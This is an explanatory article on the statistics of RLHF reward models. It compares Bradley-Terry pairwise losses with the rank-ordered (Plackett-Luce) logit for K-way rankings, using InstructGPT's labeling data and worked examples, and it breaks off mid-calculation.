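# Rank-ordered logit, best-worst questions and the K-way rankings used in RLHF

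## How does RLHF learn a reward from ranked responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Labelers compare several responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The influence of economics is clearest in the statistics, where economists were fitting models to people's choices and rankings decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

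Labelers often choose between just two responses, but sometimes they rank four, six or nine from best to worst. A labeler who has already read all the responses can rank them with little extra effort. However, survey researchers, who have modelled rankings since the late 1970s, keep finding that people's lower ranks seem noisier than their top ones, and they disagree about why. To see whether this problem could also affect RLHF, we need to know how a reward model turns a ranking into scores.

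### From prompt to policy

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 examples. Next, the resulting model produced several responses to each of a new set of prompts, labelers ranked the responses, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the "policy" at this stage, so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

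The roughly 31,000 prompts in that last step had no human labels, and the reward model's scores alone determined what counted as a good response. Any mistake in interpreting the rankings therefore directly affects what the policy learns.

The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training was less stable with larger reward models.

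*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Labelers therefore rank the responses, and a statistical model is used to estimate numerical rewards from the rankings.

### Random utility and the Bradley-Terry model

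That statistical model is a random utility model. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility that a person gets from alternative *i* into a part that the researcher can model and a part that the researcher treats as random:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The person picks the alternative with the highest total, *V* + ε. In RLHF, the alternatives are responses, *V* is the reward the developer wants to recover, and ε covers everything else that influenced the labeler on that occasion, such as a misread sentence or momentary annoyance at bullet points.

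To get choice probabilities out of this, one needs a distribution for ε. The usual choice is the Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel variable centred in the standard way falls below ε is

$$F(\varepsilon) = \exp\left(-e^{-\mu\varepsilon}\right)$$

where μ, as TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* explains, is the scale parameter that sets the variance. The variance is π²/(6μ²), so a large μ means little noise and a small μ means a lot.

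Now take two responses with independent noise, and suppose that the noise on response 1 happens to equal ε. The labeler prefers response 1 whenever the noise on response 2 is less than ε + V₁ − V₂, which has probability F(ε + V₁ − V₂). Averaging over all values of ε, weighted by the Gumbel density, gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mu e^{-\mu\varepsilon} \exp\left(-e^{-\mu\varepsilon}\left[1 + e^{-\mu(V_1 - V_2)}\right]\right) d\varepsilon$$

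It looks worse than it is. Substitute t = e^(−με), and the integral becomes that of a plain exponential from zero to infinity:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t\left[1 + e^{-\mu(V_1 - V_2)}\right]} dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu(V_1 - V_2)}} = \sigma\big(\mu(V_1 - V_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With μ set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Two responses with equal rewards then each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance.

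The Gumbel assumption is partly a matter of convenience. Louis Thurstone proposed a version with normally distributed noise in 1927, and according to Stanford's *Glossary* of preference-learning terms, the two are practically similar in most applications. Gumbel noise gives a formula that one can write down and differentiate without numerical integration, even with more than two alternatives.

### Why noise looks like a smaller reward difference

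Rewards and noise enter the Bradley-Terry probability only through the product μ(V₁ − V₂). Two things follow.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any probability, so the choice of zero point is arbitrary and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the labelers' own written answers had an average reward of zero.

Doubling all the rewards and halving the scale parameter μ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can infer from choices how large the rewards are relative to the noise, but not the size of either alone. In *Logit with multiple alternatives*, a set of lecture slides, Bierlaire sets μ to 1, as is usual, but warns that a parameter still exists even if it can't be identified. He shows that as μ approaches zero, every alternative becomes equally likely, whatever the rewards.

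Suppose two teams of labelers value a pair of responses identically, with a true difference of 2. The first team, which is careful (μ = 1), picks the better response 88% of the time, while the second, which is tired (μ = 0.5), picks it 73% of the time. An analyst who sets μ to 1 for both will estimate a difference of 2 from the first team and 1 from the second. The analyst can't tell from the second team's choices on that pair whether its members make more mistakes or care less about what separates the two responses.

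If the noise is the same throughout a dataset, this does little damage, because all the differences shrink by the same factor and the responses keep their order. The size of the scores does matter in the reinforcement learning step, where the policy trades reward against the penalty for drifting. But halving every score has the same effect there as doubling the penalty, which developers tune anyway. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, similarly accepts an arbitrary scale within a single context but calls for normalizing it before making comparisons across datasets.

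No single rescaling of the learned rewards can correct for noise that varies within a dataset. For example, if labelers choose their favourite response carefully but sort the bottom half of the list in a hurry, a model with one fixed μ will understate the differences among the poor responses relative to those among the good ones.

### How InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The test covered how well candidates flagged sensitive text, how they answered sensitive prompts themselves, and which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Candidates also did the ranking task, ordering several responses by overall quality, and the OpenAI researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The final choice was subjective, but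 it depended partly on how closely candidates' rankings matched the researchers'.

InstructGPT's labelers first saw the responses one at a time. They gave each an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content. They ranked the responses only after rating all of them. A survey respondent, by contrast, may not have seen the alternatives before ranking them and may tire partway through the list. The lower ranks might therefore be less noisy in InstructGPT's data than in survey data, though the paper does not test this.

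The interface also encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as ties. The team dropped these ties before training, which discarded evidence that the tied responses should have similar scores.

The training set held 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from OpenAI's customers and 6,623 from labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 responses. Ouyang and colleagues say they did this to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of *K* responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise preferences, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The paper gives no exact total, but the rankings implied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one labeler, so there is no way to tell how much of those rankings was noise.

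### The loss, and why one prompt's pairs stay together

For a single pair, the reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of what the labeler actually preferred. If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts that response *behind* by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training nudges the network's parameters, θ, to bring the average down. Over a ranking of *K* responses the formula is

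$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response of a pair, *y_l* the other one, *r* the reward model's score, *D* the set of comparisons, and the binomial coefficient the number of pairs. As Lambert explains, dividing by that number stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training. A nine-response ranking with its 36 pairs carries the same weight as a four-response ranking with 6.

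There is no μ in the formula. The loss treats the choice between the best response and the second best as exactly as noisy as the choice between the eighth and the ninth. (Splitting a ranking into pairs is also not the same, statistically, as modelling the ranking whole.)

The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as one would with independent examples, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. It began to memorize the training data at the expense of its accuracy on new data. They explained that every response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the shuffled data could trigger eight separate updates on the same text. This reward model tended to overfit after one pass through its data anyway, and repeats within a pass had much the same effect as extra passes.

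To prevent the overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. The network then scores each response once, and all the pairs share those scores in one update. Nine responses take nine runs through the network, instead of the 36 needed if each pair were treated separately. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy and loss on held-out data improved a good deal, though they print no figures comparing the two versions. In the main text of the conference version, they mention only the reduced computation.

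The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine texts all reflect one person's view, formed in one sitting, so they are not 36 independent opinions.

### How often did labelers agree?

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A second group, who had not taken the screening test and had labeled none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models' accuracy in predicting preferences was close to the labelers' rate of agreement. In a test that held out one group of labelers at a time, the models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time.

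The 72.6% agreement rate could come from near-perfect agreement about the best response and random choices among the rest, or from moderate agreement at every rank. Ouyang and colleagues do not break the figure down by rank. The first pattern is plausible, since Stanford's *Conclusion* to a textbook on learning from preferences gives the example of a user who can rank a top three with confidence but is unsure about the rest. If every pair had the same true difference and all labelers had the same values, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.6 with μ at 1. Real pairs vary far more than that, so the agreement rate is not a reliable measure of noise.

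Even if agreement were broken down by rank, low agreement at the bottom of the lists might mean either that labelers ranked carelessly or that the bad responses were about equally bad.

### Label formats before and since

Three years before InstructGPT, Ziegler and colleagues had used a simpler task. Their labelers saw four responses and picked the best, leaving the other three unordered. Four options spread the cost of reading the prompt over more responses than two would. The loss came from the same Gumbel model, extended from two alternatives to four. With *b* as the chosen response, it is

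$$\text{loss}(r) = -E\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}\right]$$

Economists had long treated a full ranking as a series of such choices, the idea behind the rank-ordered logit. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way choices in two of their tasks, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of choices about the sentiment of a text and 46% of choices about summaries. These rates are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which is for choices between two responses, where guessing would give 50%.

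Pairwise comparisons became the norm instead of K-way rankings. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that by 2026 almost everyone trains on pairs, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the typical dataset the same way and call Bradley-Terry the predominant model for it.

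Labelers often grade how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert writes that the most common way to collect preferences is a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points, which left no middle option and forced a preference. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the strength as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Chat products also collect thumbs up or down on single responses, and image generators record which of several pictures a user selects, much like Ziegler and colleagues' task.

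Many of the labels no longer come from people. Manning, the publisher of the 2026 edition of Lambert's book, describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation, but the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected, so outsiders can't tell how many companies still ask labelers to rank more than two responses at a time.

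## How does one ranking become a series of choices?

Ziegler and colleagues' labelers picked only the best of four responses. If they had then picked the best of the remaining three, and then the better of the last two, they would have produced a complete ranking. The rank-ordered logit treats a ranking as a series of such picks and applies the formula for Ziegler's single choice to each one.

### The best, then the best of the rest

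Say a labeler ranks four responses, A, B, C and D, whose exponentiated rewards, e^V, are 4, 3, 2 and 1. (The rewards themselves are then about 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.) It's easiest to think of the exponentiated rewards as weights. At stage 1, the chance of picking A is its share of the total weight, 4/10. The labeler then sets A aside. The remaining weights add up to 6, so B has a 3/6 chance of being the next pick, and after that C has a 2/3 chance against D. D comes last by default. Multiplying the three gives

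$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.133$$

ABCD is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, but a labeler with these rewards would produce it less than one time in seven. They would produce the reverse order, DCBA, about one time in a hundred.

For *K* responses, write *r_k* for the response in place *k* and *S_k* for the set of responses still available at stage *k*. Then

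$$P(r_1 \succ r_2 \succ \dots \succ r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{V_{r_k}}}{\sum_{j \in S_k} e^{V_j}}$$

As with pairs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. For a ranking, this is a sum with one term per stage. For ABCD, the terms are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.41. A ranking of four responses therefore contributes the same loss as three separate choices.

### Why the stages are independent

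It isn't obvious that a ranking can be treated as a series of independent choices, because in the random utility model each response has one noise term that stays the same throughout the ranking. Once we learn that A came first, we know that the noise on B wasn't large enough to lift B above A. In general, that knowledge changes the odds between B and C.

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, consider a case with three alternatives, A, B and C, and uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. By their figures, B ranks above C in 71.9% of all rankings, but in only 68.8% of those where A is ranked first. An analyst who treated the second stage as a new choice between B and C, ignoring the first stage, would slightly overestimate how often B is chosen.

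With Gumbel noise the odds don't move at all. An April 2026 post in *Survey Statistics*, a series on a Columbia University blog, sketches a neat proof, taken from a 2023 paper by Powell on races in which the last competitor still running wins. The trick is to turn each utility into a waiting time, T = e^(−U), so that the highest utility becomes the shortest wait. With the scale parameter μ set to 1, the Gumbel formula gives

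$$P(T_i > t) = P(U_i < -\ln t) = \exp\left(-e^{\ln t + V_i}\right) = e^{-w_i t}, \qquad w_i = e^{V_i}$$

A ranking of four items can be modelled as the order in which four alarm clocks ring. The clocks go off at random, at rates of 4, 3, 2 and 1 per hour, and the wait for each follows an exponential distribution, the usual model for the time until a radioactive atom decays.

The chance that A rings first comes from adding up, over every possible time *t*, the chance that A rings at *t* while the other three are still silent:

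$$P(A \text{ first}) = \int_0^{\infty} 4e^{-4t}\, e^{-(3+2+1)t}\, dt = \frac{4}{10}$$

The exponential distribution is also *memoryless*. If a clock has not rung by time *s*, the chance that it does not ring for another *t* hours is e^(−w(s+t))/e^(−ws) = e^(−wt), the same as for a clock just switched on. So whenever the first clock rings, and whichever one it is, the others effectively start again from zero with their old rates. If A rings first, B rings next with probability 3/6. The same argument applies to C and D after B rings.

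According to a theorem that Bergland (1993) reviews in *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings*, if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, a ranking splits into a series of choices only when that distribution is the Gumbel, which Bergland calls the "double exponential".

Two accounts of how a labeler ranks responses lead to the same formula. In one, the labeler forms a single impression of each response and sorts them. In the other, the labeler looks at the remaining responses afresh at every stage, with new noise each time. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, shows that the two give the same probabilities under Gumbel noise and is inclined to call the match "a bit of a fluke". The model therefore doesn't require labelers to pick responses in order from best to worst, and Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models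 for Sets of Ranked Items*, stress that the series of choices is only one interpretation of it. InstructGPT's labelers rated every response before ranking any, and their rankings could still have fitted the model.

The two stories are no longer equivalent if the rewards or the noise distribution differ between stages. Yan and Yoo point out that no distribution for a single set of noise terms leads to a formula with different coefficients at each stage. An analyst who wants noisier lower ranks in this formula therefore has to adopt the second story, in which each stage has fresh noise.

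### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

When all four responses are available, the labeler picks B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 2. Once A is removed, B's chance is 3/6 and C's is 2/6, which is still 3 to 2. The odds are also the same if the labeler sees only B and C. Economists call this *independence from irrelevant alternatives*: the odds between two items don't depend on which other items are available. Allison and Christakis explain that in a ranking, the odds also can't depend on how many items the person has already placed or in what order.

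This can fail when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose a labeler compares only A and B, and B wins 3/7 of the time, or 43%. Now add A′, a copy of A with one comma moved and the same weight of 4. The model lowers B's chance of coming first to 3/11, or 27%. But a labeler who prefers B to A will also prefer B to A′, so B should still come first about 43% of the time. The model is also wrong at the second stage. Once A has come first, it gives A′ a 57% chance of beating B, but A′ would follow A almost every time.

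The model goes wrong here because its derivation assumed independent noise, but A and A′ share theirs. Whatever made the labeler like one applies to the other. The example is plausible for RLHF, where the responses to a prompt often come from the same language model and can be nearly identical, especially if the prompt has a short factual answer.

Allison and Christakis defend the assumption as a workable approximation. They argue that it is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, and that attempts to relax it usually make a model hard to compute or leave some of its parameters impossible to determine. They add that rankings make violations easier to detect, because each person reveals more about their preferences. For example, with the copied response, first choices alone would show B winning more often than expected, which might only mean that B is good, whereas full rankings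 would repeatedly show A and A′ side by side.

### How one model got three names

Luce, a psychologist, based the model on his choice axiom, from the 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Under this axiom, splitting a choice from a large set into two steps doesn't change the probabilities. In Marden's example, the chance that Coke is someone's favourite of four soft drinks equals the chance that the favourite is a cola times the chance that Coke beats Pepsi. For our four responses, A's 4/10 is likewise the 7/10 chance that the best response is A or B, times the 4/7 chance that A beats B. If no item is certain to lose to another, the axiom implies that each item has a weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights.

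In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) looked for probability distributions over orderings and applied his results to voting data. He described the version relevant here as a horse race in which each horse has some chance of winning. To find the chance that a horse comes second behind a given winner, he removed the winner and rescaled the other horses' chances of winning to sum to one.

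Marketing researchers and economists then arrived at the model separately, both by extending the logit model of a single choice. Punj and Staelin (1978) used it to study how the size, cost and quality of business schools affected students' rankings of the schools that had admitted them. Beggs, Cardell and Hausman (1981) wanted to estimate the demand for electric cars, which hardly anyone could buy at the time, so they worked from people's rankings of hypothetical cars. Chapman and Staelin (1982) published a procedure that uses the information in rankings to estimate the logit model more efficiently.

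Economists named the model the *rank-ordered logit*. Marketing researchers called it the *exploded logit* because it splits one ranking into several choices. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call it *Plackett-Luce*. The manual entry for *cmrologit*, a command that fits the model in the statistics program Stata, lists all three names and a fourth from market research, "choice-based method of conjoint analysis".

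The names have lasted mainly because each field learned the model from its own papers. A reader of the *Survey Statistics* post commented that they had long used and recommended such models but had never heard them called "exploded". There are practical reasons too. Allison and Christakis chose "exploded logit" because "rank-ordered logit" is easy to confuse with the cumulative logit, a different model for ratings of a single item on an ordered scale. In machine learning, "Plackett-Luce" pairs naturally with "Bradley-Terry", the name for its two-item case, and *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

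In 1994, Allison and Christakis noticed that the formula for a ranking is identical to the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to analyse the order in which patients die. Researchers could therefore fit rankings with existing survival software, and Stata still does so internally. The alarm clocks make the connection less surprising, but three decades later Nagpal, at Meta, presented it as relatively little known and explained what it means for reward models.

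### Building the ranking from the bottom

A labeler might just as well start by throwing out the worst response, then the worst of what is left, and so on. To model this, invert the weights, so that A, B, C and D have weights of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for being the *worst*. The inversion leaves every two-way comparison as it was: B is worse than A with probability (1/3)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 4/7, exactly the chance that A is better than B. But the probability of the whole order changes:

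$$P(D \text{ worst, then } C, \text{ then } B) = \frac{1}{25/12} \times \frac{1/2}{13/12} \times \frac{1/3}{7/12} = 0.480 \times 0.462 \times 0.571 = 0.127$$

That is close to 0.133, but other probabilities move more.

| Event | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| The order is ABCD | 0.133 | 0.127 |
| A comes first | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| D comes last | 0.551 | 0.480 |

The Gumbel distribution's long right tail explains the gap. A mediocre response occasionally gets a large random boost and jumps to the top, while equally large drops are rarer. Upsets are therefore more common at the top of the ranking when the labeler works from the best down, and at the bottom when the labeler works from the worst up.

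Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that the two directions can't be reconciled, a result that the psychologist John Yellott calls an impossibility theorem. A version of the proof in Marden's notes needs only three items, with weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The order ABC has the same probability in both directions only if b² = ac, and the order ACB only if c² = ab. Both conditions hold only if all three weights are the same, which makes every order equally likely.

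The Stata manual has an example from a Dutch study in which personnel managers ranked fictitious job applicants. It analyses eight of the rankings, for a research job, in both directions. Good grades raise an applicant's attractiveness by 1.98 in the best-first analysis but lower their unattractiveness by only 1.21 in the worst-first one. For a year of work experience, the figures are 2.32 and 2.15. A degree that fits the job has a small negative coefficient in both analyses, so it appears to make applicants slightly less attractive and also slightly less unattractive. With only eight rankings, much of this is chance, and according to the manual the differences don't usually matter much. The best-first version fits these data a little better.

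Symmetric noise, such as Thurstone's normal distribution, avoids the problem but loses the simple formula. Bergland, who wanted to use people's worst choices as well as their best, called the mismatch "quite damaging" to this type of model.

### Rankings that stop early

People often rank only their favourites. Under the rank-ordered logit, the probability of a top-*m* ranking is the product of the choice probabilities from the first *m* stages.

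$$P(r_1 \succ \dots \succ r_m \succ \text{the rest}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{e^{V_{r_k}}}{\sum_{j \in S_k} e^{V_j}}$$

The unranked responses stay in every denominator because they were available at each stage and not chosen. If a labeler puts A first and B second and then stops, the probability is 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2. The probabilities of the two complete rankings that fit this answer, ABCD (0.133) and ABDC (0.067), add up to the same value. Ziegler and colleagues' loss is based on the formula with *m* = 1, and setting *m* = K − 1 gives the full rank-ordered logit.

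Adding the probabilities of the possible orders also works when the labeler picks the two best responses without saying which is better. A then B has a probability of 0.2 and B then A has a probability of 3/10 × 4/7 = 0.171, so the probability of picking A and B is 0.371. Albagli (2026), in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, proves that this gives the same answer as a more complicated model from 1999. That model had seen little use, perhaps because of its difficult notation and the lack of ready-made software.

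Ties can be treated in much the same way. Allison and Christakis assume that someone who ties B and C prefers one of them, but we don't know which. If A is first and D last, the probability of the tied ranking is that of ABCD plus that of ACBD, or 0.133 + 0.100 = 0.233. This keeps the information that B and C both beat D, but it ignores the hint that B and C are close, as does InstructGPT's dropping of ties. According to Stata, it might be more realistic to assume that tied items are close in value, but the resulting model is harder to compute.

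### The same rewards at every depth

Survey researchers usually write an alternative's value as a weighted sum of its attributes, such as a car's price and range. The weights are called coefficients. The rank-ordered logit uses the same coefficients at every stage, so researchers can estimate them from first choices alone, from the first two ranks, or from the whole ranking. Yan and Yoo explain that if the model is right, all of these estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, and leaving out the lower ranks only makes them less precise.

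We can check this in the four-response example. Across many rankings, C comes first 20% of the time and D 10% of the time, so first choices alone imply that C has twice the weight of D. The final stage should give the same ratio, with C winning two-thirds of the time when C and D are the last two left. If labelers hurry through the final choice, so that μ falls to 0.5 there, C will win only 59% of the time, and an analyst who looks at that stage alone will conclude that C has 1.4 times the weight of D.

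One way to test the prediction is to fit the model twice, once to first choices and once to the full rankings, and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Economists call this a Hausman test. Stata runs one on the eight rankings from the Dutch study. The coefficient for good grades is 1.51 from the first choices and 1.87 from the rankings, with standard errors of 1.11 and 0.45. All four coefficients in the comparison are more than twice as precise with the full rankings, which is why researchers are reluctant to discard the lower ranks. The overall difference is not significant (p = 0.67), but eight first choices are far too few to settle the question, and according to the manual, tests of this kind often miss real differences.

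Allison and Christakis use a more direct test: they fit one model that lets the coefficients differ between early and late ranks. Survey researchers with larger samples than Stata's have often found that the coefficients do change, usually shrinking towards zero as they add lower ranks.

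## How does the InstructGPT loss differ from a rank-ordered logit?

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking from InstructGPT's labelers into pairs and trained on the pairs as though a labeler had judged each one separately, instead of fitting a rank-ordered logit to the whole ranking. This method is called pairwise splitting or rank-breaking. If people's lower ranks are noisier, the damage to a reward model will depend partly on which loss the developers chose. The comparison below starts with the case where the noise is the same at every rank.

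### Six contests or three choices

Number the responses by the place the labeler gave them, so that V₁ is the reward of the top response and V_K that of the bottom one. Before any averaging, the two losses for a single ranking are

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{i<j} \Big[\log\big(e^{V_i} + e^{V_j}\big) - V_i\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big[\log\big(e^{V_k} + e^{V_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{V_K}\big) - V_k\Big]$$

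Each term in both losses is the log of the sum of the competing responses' exponentiated rewards, minus the winner's reward. The losses differ in how many responses each term compares. For the ranking ABCD, the rank-ordered logit has one term for A beating B, C and D together, while the InstructGPT loss has three separate terms, for A against B, A against C and A against D. The last stage, C against D, is the same in both.

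With the weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the rank-ordered logit gives ABCD a probability of 0.133. The six pair probabilities multiply to

$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.091$$

This is the probability that six different labelers, each shown one pair, would give those six answers. Their answers could also contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can produce. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, 40 contain a cycle, and all 64 are equally likely if the four responses have equal rewards. With nine responses and a coin toss for each of the 36 pairs, the results would form a consistent order about once in 190,000 tries. Pairs taken from a single ranking always form a consistent order, so they are far from independent.

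Both losses need only one score per response, so neither is harder to compute. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents them as alternative ways to train a reward model.

### Why both recover the same rewards

The InstructGPT loss gets the right answer despite its false assumption of independence, because the other items in a ranking don't affect how often one item finishes above another. Whether B's alarm clock rings before C's depends only on those two clocks. Across many complete rankings, B therefore finishes above C 3/5 of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for B and C alone.

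Each term of the pair loss is thus correct on its own. The average loss for B and C is lowest when the reward model gives B a 3/5 chance of ranking above C, and the true rewards minimize the average loss for all six pairs at once. Dependence between the pairs doesn't change this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. It affects only how much the estimate varies from one sample of rankings to the next.

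*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer, and that labelers rank according to the rank-ordered logit with the same noise throughout. Under those assumptions, it proves that both estimators converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rankings. Fixed features are a simplification, because InstructGPT's developers trained the whole network, so the features changed along with the weights.

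Splitting rankings into pairs has an advantage if labelers work from the bottom, discarding the worst response first. Working in that direction changes the probabilities of whole rankings, as the previous section's figures showed, so a best-first rank-ordered logit would be the wrong model and would give somewhat wrong rewards. But the chance that B finishes above C stays at 3/5. A developer who splits the rankings therefore recovers the right rewards without having to know in which direction the labelers worked.

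### How hard each loss pushes the bottom response

The derivative of the loss determines how strongly training pushes each response's score up or down. Suppose the reward model initially scores four responses equally. At stage 1 of the rank-ordered logit, each response has a 1/4 chance of winning, so the winner gets a push of 1 − 1/4 = +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. At stage 2, three responses remain, so the winner gets +0.67 and each loser gets −0.33. At stage 3, two remain, so the winner gets +0.5 and the loser gets −0.5.

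The second-place response lost the first stage and won the second, for a total of −0.25 + 0.67 = +0.42. The last-place response lost all three stages, for a total of −1.08.

The pair loss is simpler. Every comparison between equally scored responses gives the winner +0.5 and the loser −0.5. With four responses, the top one wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, the third wins one and loses two, and the last loses all three.

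| Place | Rank-ordered logit | Pair loss, before averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.08 | −1.5 |

InstructGPT's averaging divides the last column by 6, which changes its overall size but not its proportions.

The pair loss pushes the top response up as hard as it pushes the bottom one down. The rank-ordered logit pushes the bottom response down 44% harder than it pushes the top one up, and hardly moves the third. The bottom response receives 46% of the total push, compared with 38% under the pair loss. It is pushed harder because it loses every choice in the ranking, whereas the top response wins only one choice among four responses, which is mildly informative.

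The gaps between neighbouring places also matter, because they determine how much effect it has when a labeler puts two neighbouring responses in the wrong order. In the pair loss, each gap is a third of the distance from top to bottom. In the rank-ordered logit, the gap between third and fourth place is 55% of that distance, and the gap between first and second is only 18%. How a labeler orders the two worst responses therefore has three times the effect of how they order the two best.

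When *m* equally scored responses remain, splitting that stage of the rank-ordered logit into pairwise comparisons multiplies its gradient on each score by *m*/2. In a ranking of four, the multipliers for the three stages are 2, 1.5 and 1. In a ranking of nine, the first stage is multiplied by 4.5 and the last by 1. So, at least near equal scores, the pairwise loss acts like a rank-ordered logit with extra weight on the top of the list, and noise concentrated in the lower ranks would affect the two losses differently.

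These figures describe the start of training, when the reward model scores all the responses equally. Once it has learned the weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, another labeler's ranking of ABCD produces pushes of +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 under the rank-ordered logit, and +0.96, +0.22, −0.40 and −0.78 under the pair loss. The rank-ordered logit no longer pushes the bottom response harder than the top one, because the model already scores D lowest.

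### What splitting costs in precision

If the model is right, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than maximum likelihood. The rank-ordered logit is the full likelihood of the ranking, while the pair loss is not and gives the stages unequal weights that differ from the best ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient, and they give variance formulas for both estimators.

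They also ran a simulation in which they drew three features for each response, and the true weights, from normal distributions. They then fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 simulated rankings. Both estimates got closer to the true weights as the number of rankings grew. The rank-ordered logit had the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine responses than with four.

The finite-sample error bounds, however, appear to strongly favor splitting long rankings into pairs. The bound for the full-ranking estimator contains a factor of K⁴ under a square root, and the bound for split pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a loose proof, and the simulation suggests they are right.

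In a simple case, we can calculate how much precision is lost by splitting a ranking into pairs. Suppose the reward depends on one feature, which has a variance of 1 and varies independently across responses, and suppose all the rewards are equal, so that every order is equally likely. The Fisher information measures how much a ranking adds to the precision of the estimated weight on that feature. Doubling the information halves the variance of the estimate.

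For a single pair, the outcome is a coin toss with a variance of 1/4, and the difference between two independent features has a variance of 2. Multiplying these gives information of 0.5. For a stage with *m* responses left, the information is the expected variance of the feature among those *m* responses, which is (m−1)/m. With two left this is again 0.5, as it should be. A ranking of four therefore carries

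$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2} = 1.92$$

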